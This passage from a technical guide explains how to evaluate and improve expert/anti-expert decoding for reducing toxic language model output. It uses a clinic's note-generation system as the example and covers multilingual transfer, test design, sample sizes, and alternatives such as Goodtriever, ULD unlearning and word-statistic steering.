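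Translated comments did better, which is surprising because translation tends to soften abuse. Toxic English comments generally received lower scores after translation, except into Portuguese. Pozzobon and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that much of Perspective's multilingual training data was translated from English. If so, reference models trained on translations would match Perspective's scoring better, but would not necessarily work better for Spanish readers.

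The last two rows matter most for a deployer with little data. The weaker result came from models trained on the same 13,000 English comments translated into every language. Translating a different 13,000 for each language more than tripled the reduction for Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but made almost no difference for high-resource languages (36 against 38 per cent). So a shortage of varied examples probably caused part of what looked like a language problem. A clinic that pays for translation should translate different comments for each language.

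### Languages added later

Pozzobon and colleagues also added the high-resource languages one at a time, retraining the reference models at each step. They measured carry-over by summing the fall in maximum toxicity across all the languages except the new one.

Fine-tuning the reference models on English alone lowered the scores of the other five languages by a total of 0.28, or about 0.06 each. Training on native comments in all six languages lowered the average score from 0.37 to 0.27. The English models therefore gave some protection in languages they had not been fine-tuned on, perhaps half as much as training on all six. This worked because mGPT had already learned all six languages in pretraining. The original GPT-2 reference models have no comparable multilingual pretraining.

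The effects of later additions were less predictable. Adding Russian second improved the other languages' scores by 0.03, but adding it last in a different sequence improved them by 0.13. Adding Portuguese right after French slightly raised toxicity in other languages. Changing the order in which languages were added shifted DExperts' score in a given language by 0.10 on average, which is as large as the total benefit of steering in the first experiment. The shift was only 0.03 for Goodtriever, a retrieval-based alternative. Anyone who adds a language to the reference corpus therefore has to retest the old languages, and should be wary of small differences between single training runs.

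### Why English preference tuning travels further

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) studied languages missing from the training text using a different method, direct preference optimisation. It trained mGPT on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, then tested the model in 17 languages on prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Toxicity probability fell from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent, while perplexity rose from 18.7 to 23.7.

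Larger models improved less, with the figure falling from 64.2 to 20.1 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 56.8 to 23.2 per cent in Aya-23 8B. Li and colleagues attribute this to having trained less than 2 per cent of the parameters in those models. In mGPT, the gains were smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least pretraining text.

An English offset may not do as well as English preference tuning, because preference tuning changes the weights of the model that generates the text. Li and colleagues found 36 units in mGPT, out of 196,608, that respond to toxic prompts in many languages, and some of these promote related words in several languages. Turning the 36 units down by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and English preference tuning had weakened the same units. DExperts does not change the base model's units, so it can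 correct Korean text only if fine-tuning on English comments has changed the expert's Korean predictions differently from the anti-expert's.

The two sets of figures are also not directly comparable. Both studies used mGPT and Perspective, but with different prompts, training data and sampling settings.

If the preference-tuned mGPT were the expert and the original mGPT the anti-expert, steering the original at α = 1 without truncation would reproduce the tuned model exactly, including its gains in all 17 languages. Using the same pair to steer a larger multilingual model would be proxy-tuning. It is not known whether the gains in Hindi or Korean would carry over to the larger model, but testing this would take fairly little compute.

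## Testing a steered model on deployment text

The clinic can't learn from published results whether its own reference models will suppress the word "breast" in an examination note, so it has to test them on its own text. Testing takes the least work if the clinic examines the reference models first, then the offset they produce, and only then generates text with the steered system.

### Sampling the text

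Before release, testers can try the steered model on the clinic's existing notes and patients' messages. They should add drafts written by the base model, because the reference models process partial outputs as well as prompts. They should also label each text by domain, dialect, language and task, and group texts that share the same labels. One group might be cardiology discharge summaries, and another might be medication questions from patients who write in African American English (AAE).

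Taking a fixed number of texts from each group is better than sampling in proportion to traffic, which would leave the rare groups with almost no texts. Half of each group can be used to choose α and the other half for the final test. For comparisons between dialects, people should write the matched texts, because some of Mire and colleagues' reward models reversed their preference when the texts were machine-translated.

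Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, give a reason to divide deployment text finely. They fine-tuned models on real queries to OpenAI's chatbots and tested them on queries from other months, places or kinds of user. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the same kind of query as the test. When the months differed, the mismatched model lost 44 per cent of comparisons and won 37 per cent. When the kinds of user differed, it lost 88 per cent and won 2 per cent, although the paper grouped users only by how early they started and how often they wrote.

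The two results aren't directly comparable, because both models in the month tests had trained on the earlier queries. The 88 to 2 score is also surprisingly lopsided and depends on one automatic judge. Still, it suggests that a clinic should separate its heavy users from its occasional ones.

### Comparing perplexities

Testers then run the expert, the anti-expert and their untuned parent on each group's text and on held-out reference text. The held-out text consists of comments from the same source as the reference corpus that neither the expert nor the anti-expert saw in training.

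Comparing the expert with the anti-expert gives the average offset without further work. Over the tokens that a text actually contains,

$$\text{mean offset} = \ln\frac{\text{anti-expert's perplexity}}{\text{expert's perplexity}}$$

If the expert has a perplexity of 90 on harmless messages from patients and the anti-expert has 60, the mean offset is −0.41 per token. The pair therefore scores these messages as more typical of toxic comments than of harmless ones, which is an early warning of over-correction.

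Comparing the expert with its parent shows how much fine-tuning helped on the deployment text. If the expert predicts comments much better than its parent but clinical notes no better, its training probably taught it little about clinical notes. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used the same comparison to tell newsgroup posts from film reviews.

Evidence is mixed on whether perplexity alone can identify unfamiliar text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it to measure how unfamiliar a statement is, after checking the measure against the OLMo models' public training data. But Seegmiller and Preum found that perplexity hardly distinguished their shifted queries from random samples, and they suspect that the models had already seen similar text in pretraining. Both findings can be right, because perplexity reflects everything a model has learned, while the tester wants to know only how the text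 compares with the fine-tuning corpus.

Perplexity can even be lower on text unlike the training data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC articles and found that the perplexity of its summaries was lower for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. As a detector of those articles, perplexity scored 0.424, where 0.5 is chance. A measure based on the model's internal representations, which compares a text's distance from the training text with its distance from general web text, scored 0.958. But in their translation experiments, this measure and all the others failed to flag legal documents, whose wording overlapped heavily with the training data.

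Another option is MAUVE, which compares two whole collections of text and gives a score near 1 when they are alike. In Seegmiller and Preum's data, random samples scored 0.96, queries from different months 0.54 and queries from different places 0.05. Testers need a baseline like the random-sample score, which they can get by splitting the reference corpus at random.

None of these measures can establish that an offset is bad, because errors that both reference models make still cancel.

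### Measuring the offset

An unweighted average over the whole vocabulary would be misleading, because the log-ratio can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever produce. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem when comparing Llama with Gemma, and addressed it by weighting each token's log-ratio by its average probability under the two models. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

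For steering, the natural weights are the base model's probabilities after truncation, since only the surviving tokens can appear. Adding a constant to every offset changes nothing, so the useful quantity is the offset's spread around its weighted mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\sum_v P(v)\,\big(\Delta(v)-\bar\Delta\big)^2}, \qquad \bar\Delta = \sum_v P(v)\,\Delta(v)$$

For small α, steering moves the next-token distribution by a divergence of about $\alpha^2 s^2/2$, where $s$ measures the size of the offset. In the earlier three-token example, $s$ is 0.42 on the familiar text and 0.62 on the unfamiliar text, even though steering did almost no good there. Testers therefore have to measure separately whether steering moves the distribution in the intended direction.

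The test requires pairs of equal-length continuations for the same prompt, one acceptable and one not. Testers add up the offsets along each continuation and count how often the acceptable one has the higher total. Razin and colleagues score implicit reward models this way, counting a tie as half a correct answer, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

Some pairs should use wording absent from the reference corpus. Razin and colleagues proved that accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50 per cent in a simplified case where each response is one token and training changes only the model's output layer.

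The clinic also needs pairs in which both continuations are acceptable, such as pairs that differ in dialect or in whether they mention the breast or the lung. On these pairs, the offset should be small and should not consistently favor one kind of continuation. On a pair such as "reports pain" and "claims pain", however, a small offset means that the signal is missing.

### Checking individual examples

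An offset that is right on average can still be wrong on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) provides a good design for testing whether this happens. Its results are for activation steering, so its figures are not estimates for expert and anti-expert steering.

The researchers used 40 sets of questions about traits such as sycophancy, each question with two possible answers. For every question, they took the logit of the answer that showed the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line for each question. A negative slope means steering pushed the model the wrong way. In several sets, nearly half the questions had negative slopes. Some of the variation in slope depended on whether the answer that showed the trait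 was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

In expert and anti-expert steering, if the wanted and unwanted tokens both remain after truncation, the difference between their steered logits is linear in α, with a slope equal to the difference between their offsets. Testers can therefore get the slope for every example from one pass through the models, without fitting a line. This works only for tokens that follow the same text, so testers still have to generate longer continuations.

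Tan and colleagues also tested each vector after adding to the prompt a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait. A set's steerability before this change correlated with its steerability afterwards, at 0.89 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 0.69 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But adding a sentence is a much milder change than moving from online comments to clinical notes.

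Their measure of transfer, which divides the effect of the transferred vector by the effect of a vector built from the new prompts, would suit the clinic well. The clinic could train a second pair of reference models on its own labelled notes and compare the two offsets. If the pair trained on comments separates acceptable from unacceptable notes by 0.3 per token and the clinic's pair separates them by 1.0, then 30 per cent of the achievable correction has carried over. Liu and colleagues' results with small corpora suggest that this need not be a large project.

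### Generating and scoring text

Testers run the steered and unsteered systems on the same prompts in every group. Both runs must use the same truncation, temperature, output length, repetition penalty, number of continuations and judge version. (The 2026 replication on ToxiGen had no unsteered run.) As a quick check for bugs, testers can set α to 0 in the steering code, which should reproduce the unsteered output distribution.

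It helps to repeat the runs at several strengths, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, plus a negative one. If α = −0.5 reduces toxicity as much as α = 0.5 does, the cause is probably general disruption rather than anything the reference models learned about toxicity. It also helps to run two further baselines, the expert generating text alone and the base model with a plain instruction to avoid the unwanted language.

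The outputs need four separate scores:

- **Target property.** The judge should not have learned from the reference corpus or from labels by the same annotators. People should also read a random sample, including outputs that the judge passed.
- **Fluency.** Perplexity is not enough. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that it did not track the coherence of steered text, probably because highly repetitive text is easy to predict. Counting repeated phrases is a cheap safeguard.
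- **Relevance.** This is whether the output stays on the subject of the prompt. Detoxified models often failed here after AAE prompts.
- **Task success.** For the clinic, this means that a clinician checks the note against the patient's record. The other three tests can pass a note about the wrong organ.

Steering can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the target. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were common, and often steering one behaviour changed another but not the reverse. Similarity between behaviours did not explain these effects. The results again come from activation steering, but they are a reason to test more than the behaviours most similar to the target.

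### A 2026 evaluation suite

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods for making a model bring up a given concept in its answers. They used 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods included many kinds of activation steering, along with prompting and fine-tuning, but no expert and anti-expert pair.

The suite has 15 measures. One is how clearly the concept appears, and eleven cover side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance, maths, social bias and false refusals. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. Yang and colleagues tested each adjustable method at a range of strengths and compared every side-effect score with the unsteered model's score on the same prompts.

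On both models, no activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written for each concept without causing more side effects on average. This result hardly depended on how the researchers weighted the eleven measures. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised concept expression in the larger model by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 12 per cent of their range. Side effects generally grew with steering strength.

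To test steering outside the training distribution, Yang and colleagues kept the steering learned from English data and changed the prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table compares three methods with the unsteered model in the same language. Relevance and fluency are scored from 0 to 2.

| Method and model | Gain in concept, English → other | Loss of relevance, English → other | Loss of fluency, English → other |
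|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, 2B | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| HyperSteer, 2B | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| LAT, 9B | 0.15 → 0.26 | 0.15 → 0.40 | 0.24 → 0.28 |

HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate the steering vector, steered toward the concept as well in the other languages as in English, but it reduced relevance twice as much and fluency nearly three times as much. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect on the smaller model, 11 reduced relevance more outside English and 9 reduced fluency more.

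A combined score can hide a growing loss of relevance. Yang and colleagues merge concept, relevance and fluency into one score and report how much of the English gain remains in the other languages. LAT, which derives a direction from contrasting examples, kept 102 per cent of the gain even though its loss of relevance had more than doubled.

These losses won't be the same size in toxicity steering, because forcing an unrelated concept into an answer is bound to make it less relevant, while removing an insult is not. A change of language is also only one kind of shift. But an offset could plausibly produce the same pattern, and a tester who measured only toxicity would miss it.

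The suite's automatic judge scores concept, relevance and fluency. In the earlier work it comes from, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as human raters agreed with one another (0.57). This supports using the judge for averages over many outputs, but not for deciding whether a single clinical note is safe.

### How many outputs to test

Suppose the steered system produces 300 independent outputs and none of them fails. The true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate $p$ at which a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

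$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

A clinic that generates 10,000 notes a month could therefore have up to 100 bad ones. For other sample sizes, if every output is clean, the upper limit on the rate of bad outputs is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean outputs.

These figures assume that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean outputs is about 2 per cent. The figures also assume that the outputs are independent. Continuations of the same prompt tend to fail together, so 25 continuations of each of 12 prompts provide less evidence than 300 independent outputs, and adding prompts helps more than adding continuations.

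The limit for the whole sample doesn't apply to each group in it. If 15 of the 300 outputs are replies to messages in AAE and none of them fails, the failure rate for that group could still be 18 per cent. Testing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. To be 95 per cent confident that all twenty groups in a test have failure rates below 1 per cent, testers need about 600 outputs from each group, with no failures.

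### Interpreting the results

The causes in this table are the likeliest ones, not certainties, and more than one may apply.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models have high perplexity, but the offset ranks pairs correctly and outputs improve | The text is unfamiliar, but the errors mostly cancel | Test rare wording and longer outputs |
| One reference model's perplexity rises much more than the other's | The two corpora or models are poorly matched | Compare their training text for dialect, format and subject |
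| Offset is small on pairs with a clear harm, and steering changes little | The signal has faded | Run similar pairs on text like the reference corpus |
| Offset is small, and the unsteered model rarely fails | There is little to correct | Use prompts more likely to provoke the harm |
| Offset is large but prefers the unacceptable continuation | It follows particular words or another wrong feature | Paraphrase the pairs and list the tokens with the largest weighted offsets |
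| Offset penalises acceptable dialect or identity terms | Biased labels, biased sampling or unfamiliar text | Retrain with several random seeds, then with corrected labels |
| Offset ranks pairs correctly, but harmful output remains | Every token that survives truncation is objectionable, or α is too low | Inspect the surviving tokens and raise α in a trial |
| Toxicity falls, but relevance or task success falls too | Over-correction | Compare results at lower α and find the first token that changed |
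| Average is good, but one group fails | The reference corpus does not cover that group | Collect more test text from the group and repeat the offset tests |

### After release

For every output, the system should log the versions of the base and reference models, α, the truncation setting and the group to which the text belongs. It should also log the spread $s$ and how often steering changed the most probable token. These two numbers require little extra computation because the system already computes all the logits. The clinic can add corrections that staff make to the notes, complaints from patients and a random sample of outputs for people to review.

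The clinic should repeat the full test whenever it changes any of the three models, α or the truncation setting. When it adopts a new version of the judge, it should rescore stored outputs so that a change in the judge isn't mistaken for a change in the system. It should also test each new department, language or kind of task separately before adding it.

Text also changes when nobody has altered the system. Seegmiller and Preum found that, as months passed, queries drifted further from the training data and the models' losses grew. Later queries tended to be longer and contain more explicit formatting instructions. The clinic can compare each month's text with its original test sample and retest when the MAUVE score falls below the range it found for random splits. If $s$ changes lastingly for one group, or a serious failure is confirmed, the clinic should retest that group at once, with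 the failed prompt and several paraphrases of it added to the test set.

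## Retraining or replacing the reference models

Changing α won't supply knowledge that the reference models lack. If tests show that the offset fails on some of the clinic's text, the clinic can train the reference models on different text or get the offset from something other than two fine-tuned models.

### Wider and newer reference data

If steering doesn't reduce belittling language in cardiology notes, the simplest fix is to add cardiology notes, some with such language and some without, to the reference corpus and retrain both models. Generation takes no more compute than before, and training can be quick, since Liu and colleagues needed only about three minutes with their smallest corpora. Labelling the notes is most of the work.

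Training the existing models further on the new notes alone, without the old comments, risks catastrophic forgetting. Each training step changes weights that the model also uses to predict the old text, and nothing in the new notes corrects the model when those older predictions get worse.

In *GOODTRIEVER*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) tested this with DExperts. They sorted toxic Jigsaw comments into five domains by subject, with 1,284 to 2,389 comments in each, and introduced the domains one at a time. In one version, they trained the previous step's anti-expert further on the new domain alone. In another, they trained a new anti-expert on all the domains introduced so far. They kept the same expert throughout.

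They used 200 toxic comments from each domain as prompts. The table gives the highest Perspective score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. Their own method, Goodtriever, looks up stored examples instead of using reference models.

| System | Politics | Muslims | Race | LGBTQ | Christians | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
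| DExperts, one domain at a time | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Goodtriever, same five domains | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| DExperts, retrained on all five | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| DExperts, all Jigsaw comments | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Training the anti-expert on one domain at a time still beat no steering, but the results did not improve as training moved to new domains. Pozzobon and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Forgetting earlier domains can't be the whole explanation, because this version was worse than the retrained one by 0.08 or 0.09 in every domain, including the one it had learned last. Perhaps the anti-expert also learns general features of abuse from the comments in each domain, and loses them when it trains on a single domain.

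The retrained anti-expert was trained on fewer than 10,000 toxic comments in total. With a corpus that small, the clinic has little reason not to start training over whenever it adds a domain. If the corpus is too large for that, mixing a sample of the old text into the new training data should limit forgetting.

In the experiment, each new domain added only toxic comments, while the non-toxic corpus stayed fixed at 50,000 sentences. The most distinctive words in the domain about Muslims were "muslim", "muslims" and "islam", so the anti-expert would have learned to predict those words along with the abuse. A steered model that simply stopped mentioning Muslims would have scored well. Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for bias against marginalised groups. To avoid this weakness, the clinic's new data should include matched text for both the expert and the anti-expert.

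### Looking up examples instead of training on them

Goodtriever replaces the reference models with two datastores, one for toxic comments and one for non-toxic comments. To build them, a developer runs the base model over the comments. At each position in a comment, the system stores the model's vector representation of the text so far, together with the next token.

During generation, the base model produces the same kind of vector for the current text. The system finds the 1,024 nearest stored vectors in each datastore and turns their next tokens into a probability distribution:

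$$P_{\text{near}}(v) \;\propto\; \sum_{i:\,v_i=v} e^{-d_i/T}$$

Here $v_i$ is the token stored with neighbour $i$, $d_i$ is the neighbour's distance from the current text, and $T$ is a temperature. Closer neighbours get more weight, and a higher $T$ makes the weights more even. The distribution from the non-toxic datastore replaces $P^+$ in the steering rule, and the one from the toxic datastore replaces $P^-$. Everything else works as in DExperts, including truncation before steering.

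On the usual web prompts, Goodtriever lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.39 to 0.22, and DExperts lowered it to 0.21 at almost the same perplexity. Goodtriever took 0.019 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 0.011 without steering and 0.033 for DExperts with large reference models. Its speed advantage would be smaller against DExperts with small reference models, which only doubled the generation time in Liu and colleagues' tests.

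Memory is the larger burden. The main datastores held 51 million contexts, and GPT-2 Large represents each as 1,280 numbers. At two bytes a number, they need about 130 gigabytes before compression. Datastores about 3 per cent as large worked equally well. Using automatic labels for the comments in these small datastores lowered the score further, to 0.18, but Perspective both supplied those labels and scored the output.

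Adding a domain to Goodtriever requires only a pass over the new comments, and a developer can remove a mislabelled comment without retraining anything. In the five-domain test, Goodtriever achieved almost nine-tenths of the toxicity reduction that DExperts did after retraining on everything. However, a new base model requires new datastores, because their vectors come from that model. Pozzobon and colleagues also had to change α and $T$ to get acceptable results with OPT, Meta's 2022 family of models. Even then, toxicity in the 1.3-billion-parameter version fell only from 0.45 to 0.34.

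A clinical note may have no close neighbours among online comments, but the formula for $P_{\text{near}}$ does not account for this. If every neighbour were farther away by the same amount $D$, each term would shrink by the factor $e^{-D/T}$, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Goodtriever can therefore steer a note with 1,024 distant neighbours as strongly as a comment with 1,024 close ones.

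Suppose that after "Examination of the left", all the neighbours are about equally far away, and "breast" is the next token for four of the toxic neighbours and one of the non-toxic ones. The ratio is then 1/4, and at α = 2 steering cuts the word's weight to a sixteenth. This penalty is based on five occurrences of the word in online comments. If "breast" followed none of the non-toxic neighbours, the ratio would be zero and so would the word's probability, unless the software substituted a small positive value. The ratio is undefined for a word that follows none of the neighbours in either datastore.

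The five-domain test can't show how much this matters, because all its prompts came from the same source as the stored comments. The system already computes the distances, so the clinic could log them to flag unfamiliar texts.

### Making the subtracted model flat elsewhere

Another approach is to train the subtracted model to have no preferences outside the text it should suppress. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, developed this for unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain documents. Their method is called Unlearning from Logit Difference, or ULD. It trains an assistant model to predict the documents to be forgotten, then subtracts the assistant's logits, $z^a$, from the base model's:

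$$\tilde P = \mathrm{softmax}(z - \alpha z^a)$$

On other text, called the retain documents, training pushes the assistant towards a uniform distribution, in which every token has the same probability. This requires every token to have the same logit, say $c$. Subtracting $\alpha c$ from all the base model's logits leaves the differences between them unchanged, so

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z - \alpha c) = \mathrm{softmax}(z)$$

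ULD has no expert to cancel what the assistant learns about grammar and topic, so it depends on the assistant's output distribution being flat. If the assistant gives one token only twice the probability of another, subtraction changes the odds between them by a factor of about 1.7 at α = 0.75, the value Ji and colleagues used in their main test.

The assistant consists of the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers, its output layer and some small trainable additions. It should therefore increase the computation per token by roughly a quarter.

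A language model's predictions aren't necessarily uniform when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A model trained on no text about Geoffrey Hinton can still predict a year or a place after "Geoffrey Hinton was born in". This weakens Ji and colleagues' argument that the assistant will also be flat on text absent from its training because it has never learned the knowledge in that text. The assistant also starts from layers of a trained language model. If it is flat on new text, it is because it has generalised from the retain documents, and only experiments can establish how far it generalises.

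The main experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. In the hardest version, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to forget 20 of them. Ji and colleagues tested two additions to the assistant's training data. One was paraphrases of the questions and answers to be forgotten. The other was wrong answers to the same questions, on which the assistant was trained to give every possible next token equal probability.

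| Paraphrases | Wrong answers | Forget quality | Overlap with correct retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.0000001 | 34.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.000000001 | 84.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.51 | 72.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 86.4 |

Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical comparison with a model that was never trained on the 20 authors, so a value near zero means the two models are easy to tell apart. The last column measures how closely answers about retained material matched the correct ones. The original model scored 98.2.

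Without added wrong answers or paraphrases, subtraction severely damaged the retained answers. The assistant's output was evidently not flat on them, although they were very similar to its training data. Adding wrong answers repaired most of this damage, and adding paraphrases made the forgetting work. Even the best version lost about 12 points of overlap. The broader utility score does not reflect this loss, since it was 0.62 both before and after unlearning.

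The results were better on text less like the documents to be forgotten. In a second experiment, the assistant was trained to learn passages from the *Harry Potter* books and to stay flat on 400 paragraphs of web text. Subtracting it raised the base model's perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 9.81 to 9.95 and hardly changed its average on six standard benchmarks. So an assistant can stay flat on text from a new source, at least when that text looks nothing like the text being suppressed.

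Later tests are less favourable. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found that after ULD, a model still gave paraphrased versions of the forgotten answers an average probability of about 10 per cent, whether or not the question was reworded. *K-Bench* (2026) tested unlearning in agents, which work through a task in several steps. In three settings, ULD cut leaks of the forbidden information to between 0.075 and 0.109. But it also suppressed much of what the agent should have kept, and 73 to 89 per cent of runs degenerated. In another setting, it cut leaks from 0.450 to 0.265 with little harm. With Qwen3.5-9B, it barely changed leaks.

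Agent transcripts are very different from short questions about authors, so one likely cause of the degeneration is that the assistant's output distribution was not flat on them. Poorly chosen settings could also be responsible. Either way, the original results don't justify assuming that ULD leaves the model's output on unfamiliar text unchanged.

A related method, Offset Unlearning, keeps a second model for cancellation. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) explains that this method applies only the change in the assistant's logits since the start of its training. Offset Unlearning did much worse than ULD in Ji and colleagues' experiments. But its assistant also had a different training objective, which lowers the probability of the forbidden text without limit, so the comparison does not show that flatness works better than cancellation.

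ULD also leaves the forbidden knowledge in the base model, so *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), classes it as suppression. That matters when someone asks for their personal data to be deleted, but it is no special drawback in toxicity steering, which never removes anything from the base model.

The clinic could train an assistant to predict belittling notes and to make flat predictions on good ones. The good notes would need to include plenty of examination findings, so that the assistant learned to make flat predictions after "Examination of the left". Ji and colleagues mention sentiment control as a possible use, but there appears to be no published test of ULD on toxicity. If ULD works as intended, it will not correct an unfamiliar form of abuse at all, because the assistant's predictions will be flat there too.

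### Several anti-experts in place of one

A single anti-expert may know only one kind of unwanted text. Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025), in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, extended contrastive decoding to $K$ weaker models, which they call amateurs. Their simplest score averages the penalties:

$$\log P(v) - \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P_k(v)$$

Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models. If each model's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of three errors has variance $\sigma^2(1+2\rho)/3$. Three anti-experts trained on similar comments might have ρ = 0.9, and averaging would then lower the standard deviation by only 3 per cent.

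Training several anti-experts on different kinds of abuse should make their errors less alike, but averaging them weakens the effect of anything only one has learned. Suppose that only one of three anti-experts has learned a coded insult, and gives it ten times the probability of a harmless alternative. Used alone at α = 1, that anti-expert would cut the odds of the insult against the alternative by a factor of 10. Averaged with two that give both options equal probability, it would cut the odds by a factor of only 2.2.

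A second version, called consensus penalisation, penalises each token in proportion to the fraction of amateurs that rank it among their top predictions. It suits flaws that all weak models share, such as repetition, but is a poor choice for a harm that only one anti-expert has learned.

Sen and colleagues used GPT-2 and OPT models, all several years old. Using three amateur models instead of one raised the score for how well the continuation matched the prompt from 0.51 to 0.57. The consensus version seems to account for the gain, since the score without it was 0.49. The gain is hard to explain, because at their α of 0.1 the consensus penalty can lower a token's odds by only about 10 per cent.

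In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on toxic text replaced one of three general amateurs. A formality score for generated Wikipedia text rose from 0.74 to 0.83, and the other quality measures changed little. The paper does not report toxicity. One would expect text to become more formal when a model of online comments is subtracted without a matching expert.

Generation with three amateurs took 3.7 to 3.9 times as long as choosing the base model's most probable token at each step. Ordinary contrastive decoding took 2.1 times as long. A clinic with several labelled corpora would probably do better to train one anti-expert on all of them combined, as the five-domain experiment did.

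### Prompts in place of trained models

A capable base model can also serve as the expert and the anti-expert. The system runs it once with the normal prompt, once with an instruction to write in the wanted way and once with an instruction to write in the unwanted way. The difference between the logits from the last two runs is the offset. This method needs no reference corpus, and the model can draw on everything it learned in pretraining, including clinical language.

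ROSE, by Wang and colleagues, contrasts pairs of opposite prompts to make a model safer. *Accept or Repair* (2026) studies the same idea for questions about a passage, using the anti-expert-only rule with a changed instruction or passage in place of a trained anti-expert.

Trache's bachelor's thesis, *STEER-Away* (2026), tested prompted experts and anti-experts on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated language models' answers. Trache compared the toxicity-related Perspective scores of each generated answer with those of the answer the person had preferred. The aim was to match a user's preferences, so closer scores don't necessarily mean a less toxic answer.

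| Measure at α = 2.2 | Anti-expert prompt only | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in distance from preferred answer | 9.58% | 12.65% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (70.60% unsteered) | 68.48% | 70.22% |

Using both an expert and an anti-expert gave the better balance, as it did with trained models. However, at α = 0.25, steering with both prompts increased the distance by 8.65 per cent. Steering that weak should change little, so part of this increase is probably noise, and the 12.65 per cent may include a similar amount of noise. The results also varied by age, with distances falling by more than a quarter for users aged 45 to 64 but rising slightly for those under 45, though some of these groups were small.

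Trache's comparison leaves out a baseline that uses the expert instruction alone, without subtraction. This baseline matters most to a deployer because it takes one pass of the base model per token, while full steering takes three. The extra passes also go through the full-size model, whereas trained reference models can be much smaller.

For the clinic, the unwanted instruction might ask for notes that cast doubt on what patients report. This targets the phrase "claims to be in pain" more directly than any collection of online abuse. It works only if the base model changes the right words in response to the instruction. If the model associates hostility with a dialect or with the names of minorities, the subtraction will penalise those too.

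### Word statistics in place of trained models

An and colleagues' method, SWAI, replaces the reference models with a table of word statistics. Each token's score is its log-odds in text of the wanted class minus its log-odds in the other classes, divided by the standard error so that rare tokens do not get extreme scores. At each step, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores.

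The table below shows how often a judge model found that the output had the intended property.

| Property | Prompting | GeDi | DExperts | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | 37.1% | 39.0% | 35.1% | 84.5% |
| Politeness | 56.7% | 22.1% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| Toxicity | 50.3% | 52.6% | 76.9% | 78.3% |

The first two rows are for Llama 3.1 8B. The large gap on reading level is weak evidence about DExperts in general, because this baseline's outputs matched the intended levels no better than chance. On toxicity, the two methods were close, with DExperts ahead on F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) by 0.585 to 0.552. DExperts was also more fluent on politeness, with a perplexity of 15.6 against 25.9. So a simple table can compete with trained reference models when vocabulary clearly indicates the property, and it needs only one model at generation time.

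The table's dependence on vocabulary is also its main weakness. It gives "breast" the same score in an examination note as in an abusive comment. It also can't detect a stereotype made of ordinary words, because it scores each token separately.

A token missing from the table scores zero, but SWAI always raises 50 of the 100 candidates, whatever their scores. In An and colleagues' tests, 13 to 36 per cent of the tokens it raised were missing from the table. The share could be much higher on a note full of clinical terms, and the choice among the missing tokens would be arbitrary.

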